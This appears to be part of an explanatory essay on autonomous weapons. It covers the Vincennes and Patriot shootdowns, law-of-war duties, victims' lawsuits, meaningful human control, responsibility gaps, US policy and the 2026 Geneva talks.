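An enemy has a strong reason to deceive a weapon system, whereas other road users rarely try to deceive a car. Crowe argued that the airliner's position in a civilian air corridor did not prove it was harmless, because an attacker might fly there as a disguise. The lack of a military code proved little for the same reason. Signs that would identify an airliner in peacetime are much less reliable when an attacker can copy them. A resolution advisory does not have this problem, because both crews want to avoid the collision.

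Test results also go out of date faster for weapons. Waymo can use past miles to predict its crash rate because traffic changes slowly, but an enemy who finds a way to confuse a weapon will use that method again.

Peacetime exercises may also leave out the civilians and friendly forces that a weapon will meet. The Tornado inquiry found that Patriot crews had not trained enough in identifying false alarms. After the Iran Air shooting, investigators suggested that some target drones in missile exercises should fly like airliners. Outsiders can rarely check whether these exercises are realistic. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, for example, is classified.

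### When holding fire is dangerous

A car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but a ship that holds fire may lose its crew if an aircraft turns out to be hostile. The Vincennes's captain knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

The rule for deciding when a machine should intervene shows how hard his choice was. Let p be the probability that the approaching aircraft will attack and hit the ship unless the ship fires, and M the number of sailors who would then die. If the aircraft is otherwise an airliner with 290 people on board, firing saves more lives than it costs on average when

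p × M > (1 − p) × 290

If a hit would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, the captain would need to be at least 89% sure that the aircraft was attacking before firing. If it would kill 300, he would need to be only 49% sure. He could not have known these numbers, and the law of war does not let commanders decide simply by counting lives. But no fixed default would have been safe in both cases.

More time helps only if someone uses it to check the facts. The captain let the aircraft come about ten miles closer than he had first planned, but nobody used the extra minute and a half to read the altitude correctly.

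The choice between firing and waiting also affects who bears the risk. Drivers who trust their cars too much endanger themselves as well as others, whereas a ship's crew who fire early protect themselves at the expense of people who may have nothing to do with the fighting. The crew take on more of the risk themselves if they wait. People who operate a weapon from far away may face no danger at all, so they have less excuse for firing when in doubt.

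### Judgements required by the law of war

The law of war requires broader judgements than traffic law, which sets rules for when a car must stop or give way. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three main duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles.

- **Distinction:** attackers must aim only at fighters and military objects.
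- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Machines are best at telling military targets from civilians when the target has a clear signature. A ballistic missile follows a path that no airliner can fly, and it carries nobody. A person with a rifle is much harder to classify, because he may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or someone trying to surrender.

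Judging proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. The military value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan, which may change within an hour, and the weapon's sensors cannot measure that value. A commander can judge proportionality before launch, but that judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches for a target.

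The feasible precautions depend on the time available. A crew with one minute can do little, but designers and commanders have months. They could have shown altitude on the Vincennes's large screens, or limited Patriot's criteria to Iraqi missiles. The certification of the 737 MAX also showed that more can be done before an emergency than during one.

### Records and compensation for victims

Families of people killed in these shootings found it much harder to get compensation than the victims of car and airline crashes. Relatives of some of the Iran Air victims sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims. In *Koohi v. United States*, Reinhardt (1992) explained that the government has not agreed to pay for harm its forces cause in combat, whether through negligence or on purpose.

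The threat of a lawsuit makes a car maker more careful, which is the usual purpose of liability. But one reason he gave was that Congress did not want troops to exercise "great caution" when they might need to act boldly.

The US government offered the families money for humanitarian reasons without admitting a legal duty to pay, according to a U.S. Department of Justice opinion. Iran also brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and the 1996 settlement provided $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 for each victim. In the Key Largo case, which is under appeal, a Florida jury set compensation at $59 million for one death.

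White's widow sued Raytheon, which makes Patriot. The company replied that the Army's operators had failed to confirm the target and could have ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight. It also said that a surveillance aircraft had correctly identified White's jet as friendly. In *White v. Raytheon Company*, Stearns (2008) accepted that the family could make a basic case from public information, but dismissed the suit after finding that Raytheon could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. As a result, no court tested the company's claims. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the victims' lawyers could show the recovered data to a jury.

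Nobody was punished for any of these shootings. General Crist gave the Vincennes's air defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. These weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. The group added "meaningful" because someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them has little real control.

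The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
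- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

Suppose a Level 3 car asks its owner to take over before some road works. It meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes with the things people care about, for instance by warning a driver who is slow to react earlier, braking for a worker, and finding a safe place to stop if nobody responds. A car that stops in a fast lane beside an empty hard shoulder does not meet the condition.

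The owner meets the tracing condition if she knows when the car may need her and accepts that she must respond. She does not meet it if a salesman has told her that the car can handle everything. In that case, an engineer who chose the time budget and knew how long the slowest drivers take to respond might still meet it.

On this account, automatic braking can count as meaningful human control if it meets both conditions. A startled driver who grabs the wheel may meet neither, so holding the wheel does not guarantee meaningful control. The Patriot system failed the tracking condition when it treated a Tornado jet like a missile. On the Vincennes, the computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the ship as a whole, including its crew, did not respond to the climb.

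The conditions are a useful guide for designers, but each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and it is hard to say how much tracking or tracing is enough. An army could also claim to meet the tracing condition by naming an officer who has taken a short course on the weapon. That officer might then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Responsibility gaps

If nobody meets the tracing condition, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will create such cases. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and users of a machine that changes its own rules through experience can't fully predict it, so in his view it would be unfair to hold them responsible.

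In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that we could not fairly blame the programmers, the commander or the machine for a death. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

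One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict the exact result. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town knows that it may kill civilians, just as a drunk driver knows that he may hit someone. This argument works well when the danger is obvious, but it is less convincing when a well-tested weapon makes a mistake that nobody had reason to expect. In that case, though, people usually call it an accident and do not look for a culprit.

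Another reply is that if an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, following Sparrow's condition would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of having someone to blame. Defenders of Sparrow can answer that nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, and that armies have less reason to prevent mistakes when nobody can be held responsible for them.

Neither Aegis nor Patriot learned from experience in the way Matthias meant, and the inquiries traced each shooting to particular decisions by designers, commanders and crews. Still, nobody was punished, and the courts dismissed the families' claims. So far, secrecy and legal immunity have done more than unpredictable machines to prevent anyone from being held responsible for such deaths.

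### American policy and the case for binding limits

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The version revised in 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander can exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and tests must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts.

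This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where waiting for approval could be fatal. But the policy sets no minimum level of judgement, it binds only one country's forces, and the department can change it without asking Congress or any other government.

Supporters of a treaty want limits that governments cannot drop when a war goes badly. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. The proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require effective human supervision. These restrictions would do more than a requirement for human approval alone. For example, a rule on types of target could have required narrower criteria for what the Patriot missile system treated as a target.

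Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war already covers every weapon, and that a treaty might ban systems that would spare civilians. They also point out that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, since a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. This last objection is the most serious. The difficulty of verification makes cheating easier, but a treaty could still influence what governments buy and how they train their forces.

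### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Midway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

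The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Members agreed to work towards international rules, but they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, 2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

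Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.
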